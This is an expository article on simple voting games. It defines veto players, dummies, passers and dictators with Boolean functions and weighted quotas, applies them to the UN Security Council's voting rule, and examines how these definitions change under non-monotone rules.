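# Veto players, dummy voters and dictators in voting rules, and what they mean for power in the UN Security Council

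## What is a simple voting game, and how does the Security Council vote?

A simple voting game is a mathematical model of a group, such as a parliament, a company's shareholders or an international body, that decides by voting yes or no. The model specifies only which sets of members can pass a proposal by voting yes together. Game theorists use such models to work out how much influence a rule gives each voter, regardless of what the voters want. This influence can be very uneven. Some rules create a veto player, who can block any proposal alone, or a dummy, whose vote never changes the result. In the extreme case, a dictator's vote alone determines the result.

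The United Nations Security Council is a standard example of a simple voting game. It has the main responsibility in the UN for international peace and security, all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions, and five of its fifteen members hold a veto. Some of each member's power is a matter of politics, but some follows from the voting rule alone. Describing the power that comes from the rule requires a few terms.

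### Winning and losing coalitions

In this theory, voters choose between one proposal and the status quo. Each voter answers yes or no, and the voting rule determines from those answers whether the proposal passes. The theory leaves out the order of voting, the speeches and the voters' reasons.

Any set of voters is a *coalition*, whether or not its members have agreed on anything. A coalition is *winning* if the proposal passes when its members vote yes and everyone else votes no, and *losing* otherwise. Freixas, Freixas and Kurz (2016), in *Characterization of threshold functions*, define a simple game by three conditions: the set of all voters wins, the empty set loses, and a winning coalition stays winning when more voters join it. Machover and Terrington (2013), in *Mathematical Structures of Simple Voting Games*, require only the third condition, so their definition also allows a rule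 under which every proposal passes and one under which every proposal fails. Including these rules is convenient in the algebra, though nobody would want to use them.

A committee of three that decides by majority has four winning coalitions: the three pairs and the full committee. The pairs are *minimal winning coalitions*, meaning they contain no smaller winning coalition. The full committee is not minimal because it contains the pairs. The minimal winning coalitions determine the whole rule, because every other winning coalition is one of these with extra voters added.

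A *blocking coalition* is a set of voters who can together defeat any proposal by voting no. Equivalently, the voters outside it form a losing coalition. In the committee of three, any two members form a blocking coalition because the third cannot pass anything alone. A single member cannot block a proposal, since the other two have enough votes to pass it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, reissued 2007) contains a long chapter on simple games and an earlier discussion of the three-person majority game. Hameed's *Simple Games with Applications to Secret Sharing Schemes* credits them with introducing the concept. Lloyd Shapley then developed it into a subject of its own. Shapley's *Simple Games* (1954), a RAND Corporation memorandum, covered games in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent" and listed all of them with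 up to four players. Shapley's journal article *Simple games* (1962) presented the theory with parliamentary bodies as the main example.

Mathematicians and engineers had meanwhile been studying the same objects under other names. Freixas and colleagues trace this work to 1897, when Richard Dedekind counted the possible rules for four or fewer voters, and they point to a large literature on switching circuits, where each input is on or off. Notation from this work keeps the remaining definitions short.

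### The rule as a function

A vote by n people can be written as a list of n ones and zeros, with 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The voting rule is then a function f that takes this list and returns 1 if the proposal passes and 0 if it fails. A function whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1 is called a *Boolean function*. If f returns 1 for a list, the voters with a 1 in that list form a winning coalition.

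Four operations are useful for writing such functions down. AND gives 1 when both of its inputs are 1; the usual shorthand is to write the two inputs next to each other, so x1x2 means "x1 AND x2". OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1. NOT turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Exclusive-or, or XOR, gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The committee of three, with votes x1, x2 and x3, has the rule

f = x1x2 OR x2x3 OR x1x3.

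Each product is one of the minimal winning coalitions, so the formula amounts to "some pair has voted yes". There are eight possible vote patterns:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | f | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

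A member of a winning coalition is *critical* if the coalition would lose without that member's vote. In a coalition of two, both members are critical. When all three vote yes, none is critical, because the proposal would still pass if any one of them switched to no.

The products in the formula overlap: when everyone votes yes, all three equal 1. That is harmless for deciding whether a proposal passes but awkward for counting. Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems*, use NOT to cut the same rule into pieces that never overlap:

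f = x1x2 OR (NOT x1)x2x3 OR x1(NOT x2)x3.

The piece x1x2 covers two patterns, since x3 can take either value, and the other pieces cover one each, for a total of four, as in the table. This method saves little work for a committee of three, but with fifteen voters there are 32,768 patterns, which would be impractical to list by hand.

A rule is *monotone* if an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal that would have passed. In the table, this means that changing any voter's 0 to a 1 never lowers f. Monotonicity is the condition about joining in the definition of a simple game, restated for functions. The rule "pass if exactly two vote yes" is not monotone, because a third yes vote would defeat the proposal.

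To see what one voter contributes, fix that voter's vote and look at the rule that remains. Such a remaining rule is a *restriction* of f (Rushdi and Rushdi use the term Boolean quotient). Setting x1 = 1 in the committee's formula leaves x2 OR x2x3 OR x3, which simplifies to x2 OR x3. Setting x1 = 0 leaves x2x3. So if voter 1 is in favour, one more supporter is enough, and if voter 1 is against, both of the others must agree. The two restrictions together contain everything in the original rule, because

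f = x1(x2 OR x3) OR (NOT x1)x2x3.

The *Boolean derivative* of f with respect to voter 1 is the exclusive-or of the two restrictions, so it equals 1 exactly where changing voter 1's vote changes the outcome. Here it is (x2 OR x3) XOR x2x3. If voters 2 and 3 both say no, both restrictions give 0. If both say yes, both give 1. The restrictions differ only when the two voters are split, so the derivative simplifies to x2 XOR x3. Voter 1 therefore decides the outcome in two of the others' four possible vote patterns, which matches the two rows of the table where voter 1 is critical. The match holds for every monotone rule, because each pattern of the others' votes on which the derivative equals 1 gives one winning coalition in which the voter is critical.

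The same expression appears within a larger rule in Rushdi and Rushdi's example of a family of two parents and three children choosing holidays. A proposal passes if at least one parent and at least two children vote for it. The derivative for one child is the exclusive-or of the other two children's votes, multiplied by a term that is 1 if at least one parent votes yes and 0 otherwise. A child's vote therefore changes the outcome only when the other two children disagree and at least one parent is in favour.

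### Weights and quotas

Many organisations give their members different numbers of votes. The notation [q; w1, ..., wn] describes a rule in which voter i has weight wi and a proposal passes when the weights of the yes-voters total at least the quota q. The rule for the committee of three is written [2; 1, 1, 1].

Many sets of weights can describe the same rule, and the weights don't measure each voter's influence. Under [3; 2, 2, 1], any two voters reach 3 and no single voter does, so this is the committee of three again. The third voter has as much influence as the others, despite having half their weight.

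Some rules cannot be expressed with weights and a quota, and the family's rule is one of them. Call the parents A and B and the children C, D and E. The coalitions {A, C, D} and {B, D, E} both win, so if weights existed, their totals would add up to at least twice the quota. Swapping A and E gives {E, C, D}, which has no parent, and {B, D, A}, which has only one child. Both lose, so their totals would add up to less than twice the quota. But each person appears as often in the new pair as in the old one, so the sum must be the same, and no choice of weights and quota can meet both conditions.

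More generally, Freixas and colleagues restate a theorem that a simple game has weights exactly when no exchange of members among any number of winning coalitions can turn them all into losing ones. Their real-world example of a rule without weights is the procedure for amending Canada's constitution, which needs the support of seven of the ten provinces, together holding at least half of the country's population.

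### The Council's rule

Under Article 23 of the Charter of the United Nations, the Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent. The permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The text still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union, but the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat in 1971 and Russia now holds the Soviet one. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms, and they cannot be re-elected immediately after a term ends.

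Article 27 gives each member one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes in favour from any members, so the rule is [9; 1, ..., 1] with fifteen ones. Decisions on "all other matters" need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", and this phrase is the legal source of the veto. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) traces the phrase to the Yalta Conference of February 1945, where the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed that the permanent members should be able to block substantive decisions.

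Article 27 does not define "procedural". The Council has treated its agenda, the suspension and adjournment of meetings, and invitations to take part in its proceedings as procedural without objection, according to the United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's voting between 1959 and 1966. Whether a proposal was procedural often stays unknown, because most votes would come out the same under either rule. The result reveals it only when a proposal has enough votes in total but a permanent member votes against it, in which case it passes if it is procedural and fails otherwise. Members have sometimes disputed the classification. In September 1959 the Soviet Union objected that a plan to send a sub-committee to look into events in Laos was not procedural. The Council voted ten to one that it was, and then adopted the plan by the same margin.

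For matters of substance, let P1 to P5 be the votes of the permanent members and N1 to N10 those of the elected members. The text of the article translates into two requirements: all five P's equal 1, and the fifteen votes add up to at least 9. If the five permanent members have all voted yes, they have already supplied five of the nine votes, and the elected members must supply at least four more. If any permanent member has voted no, the proposal fails however many votes it collects, so the count no longer matters. The rule is therefore

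f = P1P2P3P4P5 AND (at least 4 of N1 to N10).

The "at least four" condition can replace the "at least nine" condition only because it is combined with the product of the five P's. Without that product, if only four elected members voted yes, they would satisfy the first condition but not the second.

This version leaves out abstention by assuming that every member votes yes or no, so a "concurring vote" counts as a yes. It also ignores the clause of Article 27 that requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on certain decisions about peaceful settlement. Rushdi and Rushdi, and Freixas and colleagues, openly make the same simplification. It is a serious one because permanent members do abstain, but the yes-or-no rule is the natural place to begin.

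A minimal winning coalition under the formula consists of the five permanent members and four elected ones. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten elected members, so there are 210 such coalitions.

The rule has weights too, which may be surprising for a rule with a veto in it. Give each elected member weight 1 and each permanent member some larger weight w, and set the quota at 5w + 4, the weight of a minimal winning coalition. The remaining task is to make sure that no coalition wins without all five permanent members. The heaviest coalition that lacks one of them weighs 4w + 10, and this is below the quota only if w is more than 6. The smallest whole number that works is 7, which gives

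[39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1].

Four permanent members and all ten elected members have a combined weight of 38, one short of the quota of 39, and so do five permanent members and three elected ones. Rushdi and Rushdi remark that the quota looks much steeper as 39 out of a total weight of 45 than as the Charter's nine votes out of fifteen, which suggest a modest majority.

### Before the enlargement

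For its first two decades, the Council had eleven members, five permanent and six elected, and a decision needed seven votes. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, the General Assembly adopted the change to fifteen members and nine votes on 17 December 1963, and it came into force on 31 August 1965. The members elected to the enlarged Council began their terms on 1 January 1966.

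The reasoning that turned nine votes into four turns the old seven into two:

f = P1P2P3P4P5 AND (at least 2 of N1 to N6).

In weighted form this is [27; 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], and it has 15 minimal winning coalitions. The enlargement allowed the elected members to pass procedural decisions without any of the permanent five, since ten elected members can reach nine votes but six could not reach seven. On matters of substance, the requirement for the permanent members did not change, but the number of elected members whose support they need rose from two out of six to four out of ten.

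## When does a voter have a veto, no say, or sole control?

The formula for the Security Council's rule on substantive matters begins with the product of the five permanent members' votes, so a single 0 among them makes the whole formula 0. In any voting rule, the vote of a voter with a veto can be written as a factor of the formula like this. A voter with no say and a voter with sole control can be described just as briefly. Textbooks define all three using coalitions, weights or formulas. For monotone rules, nearly all these definitions agree, and the main exception is the definition of "dictator".

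Every definition compares the two restrictions of the rule for one voter. For any voter i, let g be the restriction for a yes and h the restriction for a no. Then, as with the committee of three,

f = xi g OR (NOT xi) h.

In a monotone rule g is 1 wherever h is 1, so the NOT makes no difference and the formula shortens to

f = xi g OR h.

A proposal passes if the other voters' yes votes are enough without voter i, or if i votes yes and their votes are enough together with i's. Each status is an extreme case of g and h. The table includes the *passer*, a voter whose yes alone is enough to pass any proposal.

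| Status of i | Restrictions | The rule | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto player | h is always 0 | f = xi g | i is in every winning coalition |
| Passer | g is always 1 | f = xi OR h | {i} wins |
| Dummy | g and h are equal | f = h | i is in no minimal winning coalition |
| Dictator | g is always 1, h is always 0 | f = xi | {i} is the only minimal winning coalition |

We leave aside two trivial rules, the one under which everything passes and the one under which nothing does, except where we mention them.

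### Veto players

A veto player is a voter without whose yes nothing passes. Four statements about a voter i express this:

- f is 0 whenever xi is 0.
- i belongs to every winning coalition.
- Everyone except i, voting yes together, loses.
- f = xi AND g, where g does not depend on xi.

Freixas and Kurz (2014), in *The Golden Number and Fibonacci Sequences in the Design of Voting Structures*, use the second statement as their definition. *A Special Class of TU games*, a chapter of lecture notes on cooperative game theory, gives the second and third as alternatives. Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Voting Systems*, derive the fourth.

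The first statement implies the second, since a coalition without i is a vote pattern with xi = 0. The second implies the third, because the coalition of everyone except i lacks i. The third implies the first by monotonicity. If some coalition without i won, it would still win after all the other voters except i joined it, but that larger coalition loses by the third statement. The fourth statement is the first one in algebra, because if h is always 0, the formula xi g OR h reduces to xi g, which is 0 whenever xi is 0. Only the step from the third statement to the first relies on monotonicity, and it can fail when an extra yes vote can defeat a proposal.

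The third statement is the most practical because it needs only one check. Aziz (2008) points out in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* that, in a weighted rule, voter i has a veto exactly when the other voters' weights add up to less than the quota.

Some voters almost have a veto. Freixas and Kurz define a *semi-veto* player as one who belongs to every winning coalition except one, the coalition of all the other voters. Their example is the launch of Soviet nuclear weapons. Three top officials each had a "nuclear suitcase", and any two of them could authorise a launch, so one official's refusal stopped a launch unless both of the others wanted it. A three-member committee that decides by majority follows the same rule, so each member has a semi-veto but not a veto.

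### Dummies

A dummy is a voter whose vote never changes the outcome. Many game theorists call this voter a *null player*. Equivalently, g and h are equal, so the Boolean derivative g XOR h is 0 everywhere. A dummy is never critical to any coalition.

Equivalently, i is a dummy if i is in no minimal winning coalition. This condition looks weaker than the one on all coalitions because it mentions only some of the winning ones. *The power of the largest player* (2018) treats the two as the same, and Aziz proves that they are. For one direction, if i is in a minimal winning coalition, the coalition loses when i leaves, so i is not a dummy.

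For the other direction, suppose that i's vote changes some outcome. Then there is a set S of other voters that loses alone but wins when i joins. Remove members of S one at a time, keeping the coalition with i winning, until no more can be removed. The remaining coalition would then lose if any remaining member of S left. It would also lose if i left, because the remaining members of S are a subset of a losing coalition and so lose by monotonicity. It is therefore a minimal winning coalition that contains i.

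This wording makes dummies easy to find once the minimal winning coalitions are listed, because a dummy is a voter who appears in none of them. Finding dummies from the weights alone can be very hard. In a rule with whole-number weights and quota q, the yes of a voter with weight 1 matters only if the other yes-voters' weights total exactly q − 1, so the voter is a dummy if no selection of the other weights adds up to that number. Each additional voter doubles the number of selections. Aziz cites a proof by Matsui and Matsui that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for all weights.

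With few voters, simple arithmetic can be enough to identify a dummy. Freixas and Kurz recount that from 1958 to 1973, the European Economic Community's voting procedure corresponded to [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium had two each, and Luxembourg had one, with 12 votes needed to pass a proposal. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others' yes votes totalled 11. This was impossible because the other countries all had even numbers of votes, so Luxembourg was a dummy.

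*Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (2023), also by Rushdi and Rushdi, says that a dummy "defeats the purpose of the voting system". That seems right for a fixed list of voters, but whether a voter is a dummy can change when the membership does. In an example from *A Special Class of TU games*, the third voter in [4; 2, 2, 1] is a dummy. If a fourth voter with weight 1 joins and the quota stays at 4, the two small voters and one large voter together reach 4, so the third voter now has a say.

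### Dictators, and a disagreement about the word

A dictator is a voter i whose vote always equals the outcome, so that f = xi. The winning coalitions are then exactly those that contain i, so {i} is the only minimal winning coalition. Conversely, if {i} is the only minimal winning coalition, every winning coalition contains i, because every winning coalition contains a minimal one. And since {i} wins, monotonicity makes every coalition that contains i win. Aziz tests for a dictator by checking that {i} wins and that all the other voters together lose.

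A voter can be a dictator with only a little over half the votes. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) gives the example of three voters with weights 4, 2 and 1 and a quota of 4. The first voter decides everything, and the other two have no power even though they hold three of the seven votes.

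Some sources drop the second of Aziz's checks. *A Special Class of TU games* calls i a dictator whenever {i} wins, and notes that there may then be more than one dictator. The simplest case is [1; 1, 1], or f = x1 OR x2, where either voter can pass a proposal alone, so both are dictators by this definition. But if voter 1 votes no and voter 2 votes yes, the proposal passes even though voter 1 opposed it.

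Freixas and Kurz, and Valentiner and Volić (2025) in *The topology of simple games*, call such a voter a "passer" and reserve "dictator" for f = xi. Gvozdeva and Slinko (2009), in *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games*, call the passer a "weak dictator". The stricter sense of "dictator" is better because it matches the ordinary meaning of the word and allows at most one dictator per voting rule.

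The looser definition causes no problem in many textbooks because they also require the quota to be more than half of all the votes. *A Look at Power*, a section of an online textbook, defines a dictator as a player whose weight is at least the quota. On its own, that would include both voters in [1; 1, 1], but the textbook's quota requirement excludes this rule. Two coalitions with no member in common cannot both hold more than half the votes, so they cannot both win. A rule with this property is called *proper*.

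In a proper rule, the two senses of "dictator" coincide. Suppose that {i} wins. By monotonicity, every coalition containing i also wins. A coalition without i shares no members with {i}, so it loses because the rule is proper. The winning coalitions are therefore exactly those that contain i, so f = xi.

*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (2017) contains the matching argument for rules that are not dictatorships. Suppose that i wins alone and that some other voter j is not a dummy. Then j is in a minimal winning coalition, which cannot contain i because {i} would be a smaller winning coalition inside it. So {i} and this coalition both win and have no member in common, which means the rule is not proper. The disagreement over the word "dictator" therefore arises only for improper rules. These rules are awkward in any case, because under x1 OR x2, for example, one voter can pass a proposal and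 the other can repeal it just as easily.

### How the statuses constrain one another

A dictator is the only veto player, and every other voter is a dummy. If f = xi, the outcome depends only on voter i's vote, so no other vote can change it. No other voter has a veto, because {i} wins without them.

Conversely, if everyone except i is a dummy, f depends on xi alone, so i is a dictator, because f = xi is the only such monotone rule apart from the two trivial ones. But a sole veto player need not be a dictator. In [8; 6, 3, 2], an example from *A Look at Power*, voter 1 has a veto because voters 2 and 3 have only 5 votes between them. Neither of them has a veto, but voter 1 has only 6 votes and needs the support of one of them, so the rule is f = x1(x2 OR x3).

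This veto player cannot pass a proposal alone. A voter who can (a passer) and who also has a veto is a dictator, since g is then always 1 and h is always 0. If one voter is a passer, no other voter can have a veto. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe 2026) gives the reason in a proof. A veto player belongs to every winning coalition, so if {i} wins, the veto player must be i. Any rule other than a dictatorship therefore lacks veto players, passers or both. The three-member committee has neither.

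A voter can be both a veto player and a dummy only if no proposal can pass. A veto player's no vote always defeats the proposal (h = 0), and a dummy's vote never changes the outcome (g = h), so if a voter were both, every proposal would fail (f = 0). Under such a rule, every voter is both a veto player and a dummy.

### Passing and blocking

Vetoes and passers are mirror images of each other. To make this exact, swap the roles of pass and fail. The *dual* of a rule f is the rule f* obtained by reversing every vote, applying f and then reversing the result:

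f*(x1, ..., xn) = NOT f(NOT x1, ..., NOT xn).

A coalition S wins under the dual rule f* exactly when it can block under f. Suppose the members of S vote yes and everyone else votes no. The dual gives 1 exactly when f gives 0 for the reversed votes, where S votes no and everyone else votes yes, which means S can block under f.

So if i has a veto under f, then {i} can block under f and wins under f*, which makes i a passer under f*. Passers likewise become veto players, because the dual of the dual is the original rule. Dummies and dictators keep their status, since reversing xi twice gives xi again.

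In a formula without NOTs, taking the dual means exchanging AND and OR. The dual of x1 OR x2 is x1x2, so the two passers of [1; 1, 1] become veto players. The dual of x1(x2 OR x3) is x1 OR x2x3, so voter 1 can pass a proposal alone, and voters 2 and 3 can pass one together.

When a jury convicts only if all twelve members agree, one vote against is enough to prevent a conviction. Each juror therefore has a veto if "pass" means conviction, and is a passer if "pass" means no conviction. Valentiner and Volić use the American jury to show how a rule's classification depends on which result counts as 1, or "pass".

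Duality also shows how a veto can cause deadlock. If i has a veto but is not a dictator, {i} loses and so does the coalition of everyone else. If i opposes all the others, neither side can pass what it wants, and the status quo remains. A rule is called *strong* if at least one side of every split wins, so a strong rule with a veto player must be a dictatorship. The three-member committee is both strong and proper, because exactly one side always has at least two votes. Valentiner and Volić restate the standard result that a rule has both properties exactly when it equals its own dual.

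### What weights hide

*A Look at Power* asks which players are dictators, veto players or dummies in [16; 7, 6, 3, 3, 2]. The quota is 16 and the weights add up to 21. The largest weight is 7, so no voter can reach the quota alone, and there is no passer or dictator. Removing voter 1 leaves 14 and removing voter 2 leaves 15, both short of the quota, so voters 1 and 2 have vetoes. Removing either voter 3 or voter 4 leaves 18, and removing voter 5 leaves 19, so none of these three has a veto.

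When voters 1 and 2 both vote yes, they have 13 votes and need 3 more. Voter 3 or voter 4 can supply them, but voter 5, with 2 votes, cannot. If voter 3 or voter 4 has already voted yes, voter 5's votes are superfluous. The rule is therefore

f = x1x2(x3 OR x4),

and its minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. Voter 5 is in neither of them, and x5 does not appear in the formula. The restrictions give the same result:

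| Voter | Weight | Rule if the voter says yes (g) | Rule if the voter says no (h) | Boolean derivative | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | x2(x3 OR x4) | 0 | x2(x3 OR x4) | veto |
| 2 | 6 | x1(x3 OR x4) | 0 | x1(x3 OR x4) | veto |
| 3 | 3 | x1x2 | x1x2x4 | x1x2(NOT x4) | neither |
| 4 | 3 | x1x2 | x1x2x3 | x1x2(NOT x3) | neither |
| 5 | 2 | x1x2(x3 OR x4) | x1x2(x3 OR x4) | 0 | dummy |

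Voter 3's derivative is 1 only when voters 1 and 2 are in favour and voter 4 is against, so voter 3 matters only as a replacement for voter 4. Voters 1 and 2 have different weights but equal power. Any two veto players have equal power because the formula is a product that contains both of their votes, so swapping them leaves it unchanged.

A voter's status also depends on the quota, sometimes in surprising ways. An exercise in the same textbook gives three players 10, 5 and 3 votes and asks what happens at quotas of 10, 12 and 16. Working through every quota above half of the 18 votes gives four different rules:

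| Quota | Rule | Voter with 3 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | x1 | dummy |
| 11 to 13 | x1(x2 OR x3) | has a say but no veto |
| 14 or 15 | x1x2 | dummy |
| 16 to 18 | x1x2x3 | veto |

As the quota rises with the weights fixed, the smallest voter gains a say, loses it, and finally gets a veto. The largest voter starts as a dictator, then becomes the only veto player, then one of two, and finally one of three.

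Rushdi and Rushdi give an even more lopsided example, [50; 49, 49, 1]. As in the committee of three, any two parties reach the quota and none does so alone, so nobody has a veto and nobody is a dummy. The party with one vote is as powerful as each party with 49.

If the quota rises by one to 51, a large party and the small one can no longer win together. The rule becomes x1x2, which gives each large party a veto and makes the small one a dummy. If the first party then gains one seat, the result is [51; 50, 49, 1], which Freixas and Kurz use to make a similar point. The rule is now x1(x2 OR x3), so the first party is the only veto player. The party with 49 votes loses its veto and again has no more power than the party with one.

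### Unanimity and oligarchy

Under unanimity, f is the product of all the votes, x1x2...xn. The full set of voters is the only winning coalition, so everyone has a veto. Article 5 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, required the agreement of all members represented at the meeting for most decisions of the League's Council.

In some rules, the product includes only some of the voters. In [10; 7, 6, 2], another example from *A Look at Power*, a proposal passes exactly when voters 1 and 2 both support it, so f = x1x2. Such a group is an *oligarchy*, which Rushdi and Rushdi call a *clique*. Its members decide jointly, each of them has a veto, and everyone else is a dummy. Under a dictatorship the oligarchy has one member, and under unanimity it includes every voter.

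A group of voters forms an oligarchy exactly when it is the rule's only minimal winning coalition. Every winning coalition then contains the whole group, so each member has a veto. Voters outside the group are in no minimal winning coalition, so they are dummies.

A theorem in *A Special Class of TU games* leads to another test. A rule is an oligarchy exactly when the overlap of any two winning coalitions also wins. If a rule passes this test, the overlap of all the winning coalitions wins too. The voters in that overlap are the veto players, so the veto players can pass proposals by themselves and f is the product of their votes. Conversely, any two winning coalitions in an oligarchy contain all of its members, so their overlap does too and therefore wins. The three-member committee fails the test because the winning pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap only in voter 2, who loses alone.

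Many rules with vetoes are not oligarchies, because the veto players cannot pass anything without outside support. In [16; 7, 6, 3, 3, 2], voters 1 and 2 have vetoes but need voter 3 or voter 4 to pass anything. Whenever veto players need help, at least two other voters have a say. Every minimal winning coalition then contains all the veto players and at least one voter j without a veto, who is not a dummy. Since j has no veto, some other minimal winning coalition excludes j, and it must contain a different voter without a veto, who also has a say.

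## What happens to these definitions when a yes vote can defeat a proposal?

Several of the equivalences in the last section depend on monotonicity. We used it to infer "i has a veto" from "everyone except i loses", and "i can pass anything" from "{i} wins". Without monotonicity, some standard definitions no longer agree, and a few give absurd answers.

Non-monotone rules usually arise when theorists model two voters who refuse to be on the same side. If neither of two parties will join a majority that includes the other, a proposal that would have passed with one party's yes fails when the other party also votes yes, so it fails even with unanimous support. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* (2013) uses the name "Boolean game" for any yes-or-no rule that rejects what nobody supports and accepts what everybody supports, a weak requirement that a rule with two such parties doesn't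 meet.

Under a monotone rule, a voter who wants a proposal to pass can never do better than to vote yes. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) point out in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels* that without monotonicity, a voter may have a reason to vote against the outcome they prefer.

### Vetoes, passers and dictators

If a proposal passes when exactly one of three voters says yes, the winning coalitions are {1}, {2} and {3}. Every pair loses, and so does the full set.

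If a veto player is a voter without whom all the others together lose, then all three voters have a veto, because every pair loses. But voter 1 cannot stop a proposal by voting no, since it passes if voter 2 alone supports it. If a veto player must instead belong to every winning coalition, nobody has a veto.

The other wordings remain equivalent. "i belongs to every winning coalition" and "f is 0 whenever xi is 0" are the same condition in different notation. Every Boolean function can be written as f = xi g OR (NOT xi) h, so f still reduces to xi g when h is always 0. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues define a veto player as a member of every minimal winning coalition. This is also equivalent because every winning coalition contains a minimal one, with or without monotonicity, so a voter in all the minimal ones is in every winning coalition.

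The short tests for a passer and a dictator also fail under the same rule. Voter 1 wins alone and so would count as a passer, but the proposal fails if voter 2 also votes yes. Each voter wins alone and the other two lose together, so the rule would have three dictators by Aziz's test.

Defining a dictator as the voter who forms the only minimal winning coalition works for this rule, but not for f = x1 AND NOT x2. There, {1} is the only minimal winning coalition, yet voter 1 is not a dictator because a yes from voter 2 defeats the proposal. Defining a dictator as a voter i for whom f = xi avoids this problem.

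With the safe definitions, a veto player who is also a passer is still a dictator. But if everyone except i is a dummy, i no longer has to be a dictator, because the outcome depends on i's vote alone but can now be f = NOT xi as well as f = xi. If f = NOT xi, i always gets the opposite of their vote, and Abizadeh and Vetta call such a voter an "(anti-)dictator".

### Three meanings of "dummy"

For monotone rules, these three descriptions of a dummy are interchangeable:

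- The restrictions g and h are equal, so i's vote never changes the outcome.
- i is never critical in a winning coalition.
- i is in no minimal winning coalition.

Under any rule, a voter who never changes an outcome is never critical, because a critical voter changes an outcome. A voter who is never critical belongs to no minimal winning coalition, because every member of such a coalition is critical in it. The converses do not hold in general.

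Under the rule f = x1 AND NOT x2, voter 2 satisfies the second and third descriptions but not the first. Voter 2 is in no winning coalition, and so is never critical and is in no minimal winning coalition. But when voter 1 votes yes, the proposal passes if voter 2 votes no and fails if voter 2 votes yes. The restrictions for voter 2 are therefore g = 0 and h = x1, which are not equal.

The second and third descriptions differ when only {1} and {1, 2, 3} win. Since {1, 2, 3} contains {1}, the only minimal winning coalition is {1}, which does not include voter 3. But voter 3 is critical in {1, 2, 3}, because {1, 2} loses. Voter 3's vote changes the outcome whenever voter 1 votes yes.

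This example also shows where the earlier proof fails. The proof started with a losing set that wins when i joins (here {1, 2}, with voter 3 as i) and removed members as long as the coalition with i still won. Neither voter 1 nor voter 2 can be removed, because {2, 3} and {1, 3} both lose. If the rule were monotonic, {1, 2, 3} would be a minimal winning coalition, but without monotonicity the smaller coalition {1} can win.

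Published definitions of a dummy voter use different descriptions. Aziz, and Valentiner and Volić, use the second, calling a voter a dummy if removing that voter never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* uses the third. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, uses the first, requiring that adding the voter to any coalition leaves the result unchanged. Abe links this description to minimal winning coalitions only for monotone games. Only the first description is reliable when a yes vote can defeat a proposal. The choice makes no difference for Aziz or for Valentiner and Volić, who work with monotone rules.

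| Status of i | Safe for every rule | Safe only for monotone rules | Rule that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto player | i is in every winning coalition | everyone except i loses | exactly one yes of three |
| Passer | every coalition with i wins | {i} wins | exactly one yes of three |
| Dummy | g and h are equal | i is never critical; i is in no minimal winning coalition | x1 AND NOT x2 |
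| Dictator | f = xi | {i} is the only minimal winning coalition | x1 AND NOT x2 |

### Four ways one vote can fix the outcome

A proposal fails whenever a veto player votes no, and passes whenever a passer votes yes. A non-monotonic rule can also have a voter whose yes forces the proposal to fail, or one whose no forces it to pass.

| Vote of i | Forced outcome | Restriction | The rule | Name in voting theory |
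|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | fail | h is always 0 | f = xi g | veto player |
| yes | pass | g is always 1 | f = xi OR h | passer |
| yes | fail | g is always 0 | f = (NOT xi) h | no standard name |
| no | pass | h is always 1 | f = (NOT xi) OR g | no standard name |

Among monotone rules, only the two trivial ones allow a voter whose yes always defeats a proposal or whose no always passes it. If a voter's yes always led to failure, then by monotonicity their no would too, and nothing would ever pass. Likewise, if their no always led to passage, their yes would too, and everything would pass.

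The same four cases appear in biology. A Boolean network is a model in which on-or-off units, such as genes, repeatedly switch one another on and off according to Boolean functions. *Evolution of Canalizing Boolean Networks* lists the four forms and calls a function *canalizing* if one value of one input can fix the output. That paper counts constant functions as canalizing, but *The Influence of Canalization on the Robustness of Boolean Networks* (2016) excludes them. Excluding them seems better for voting, because then a voter who can force an outcome is never a dummy.

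The third form is common enough in cells to have a name, the veto function. *Boolean networks with veto functions* (Ebadi and Klemm, 2014) studies functions whose output is on exactly when at least one activating input is on and every inhibiting input is off. With one inhibitor, x1, and two activators, the function is (NOT x1)(x2 OR x3), and a 1 from x1 acts as the veto. In a model of signalling inside cells, 49 of the 152 functions fit this pattern.

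Functions like these are non-monotone only because of how their inputs are labelled. Swapping the inhibitor's 0 and 1 gives x1(x2 OR x3), the rule with a sole veto player from the last section. No relabelling makes x1 XOR x2 monotone, because a yes from voter 1 passes the proposal if voter 2 votes no and defeats it if voter 2 votes yes.

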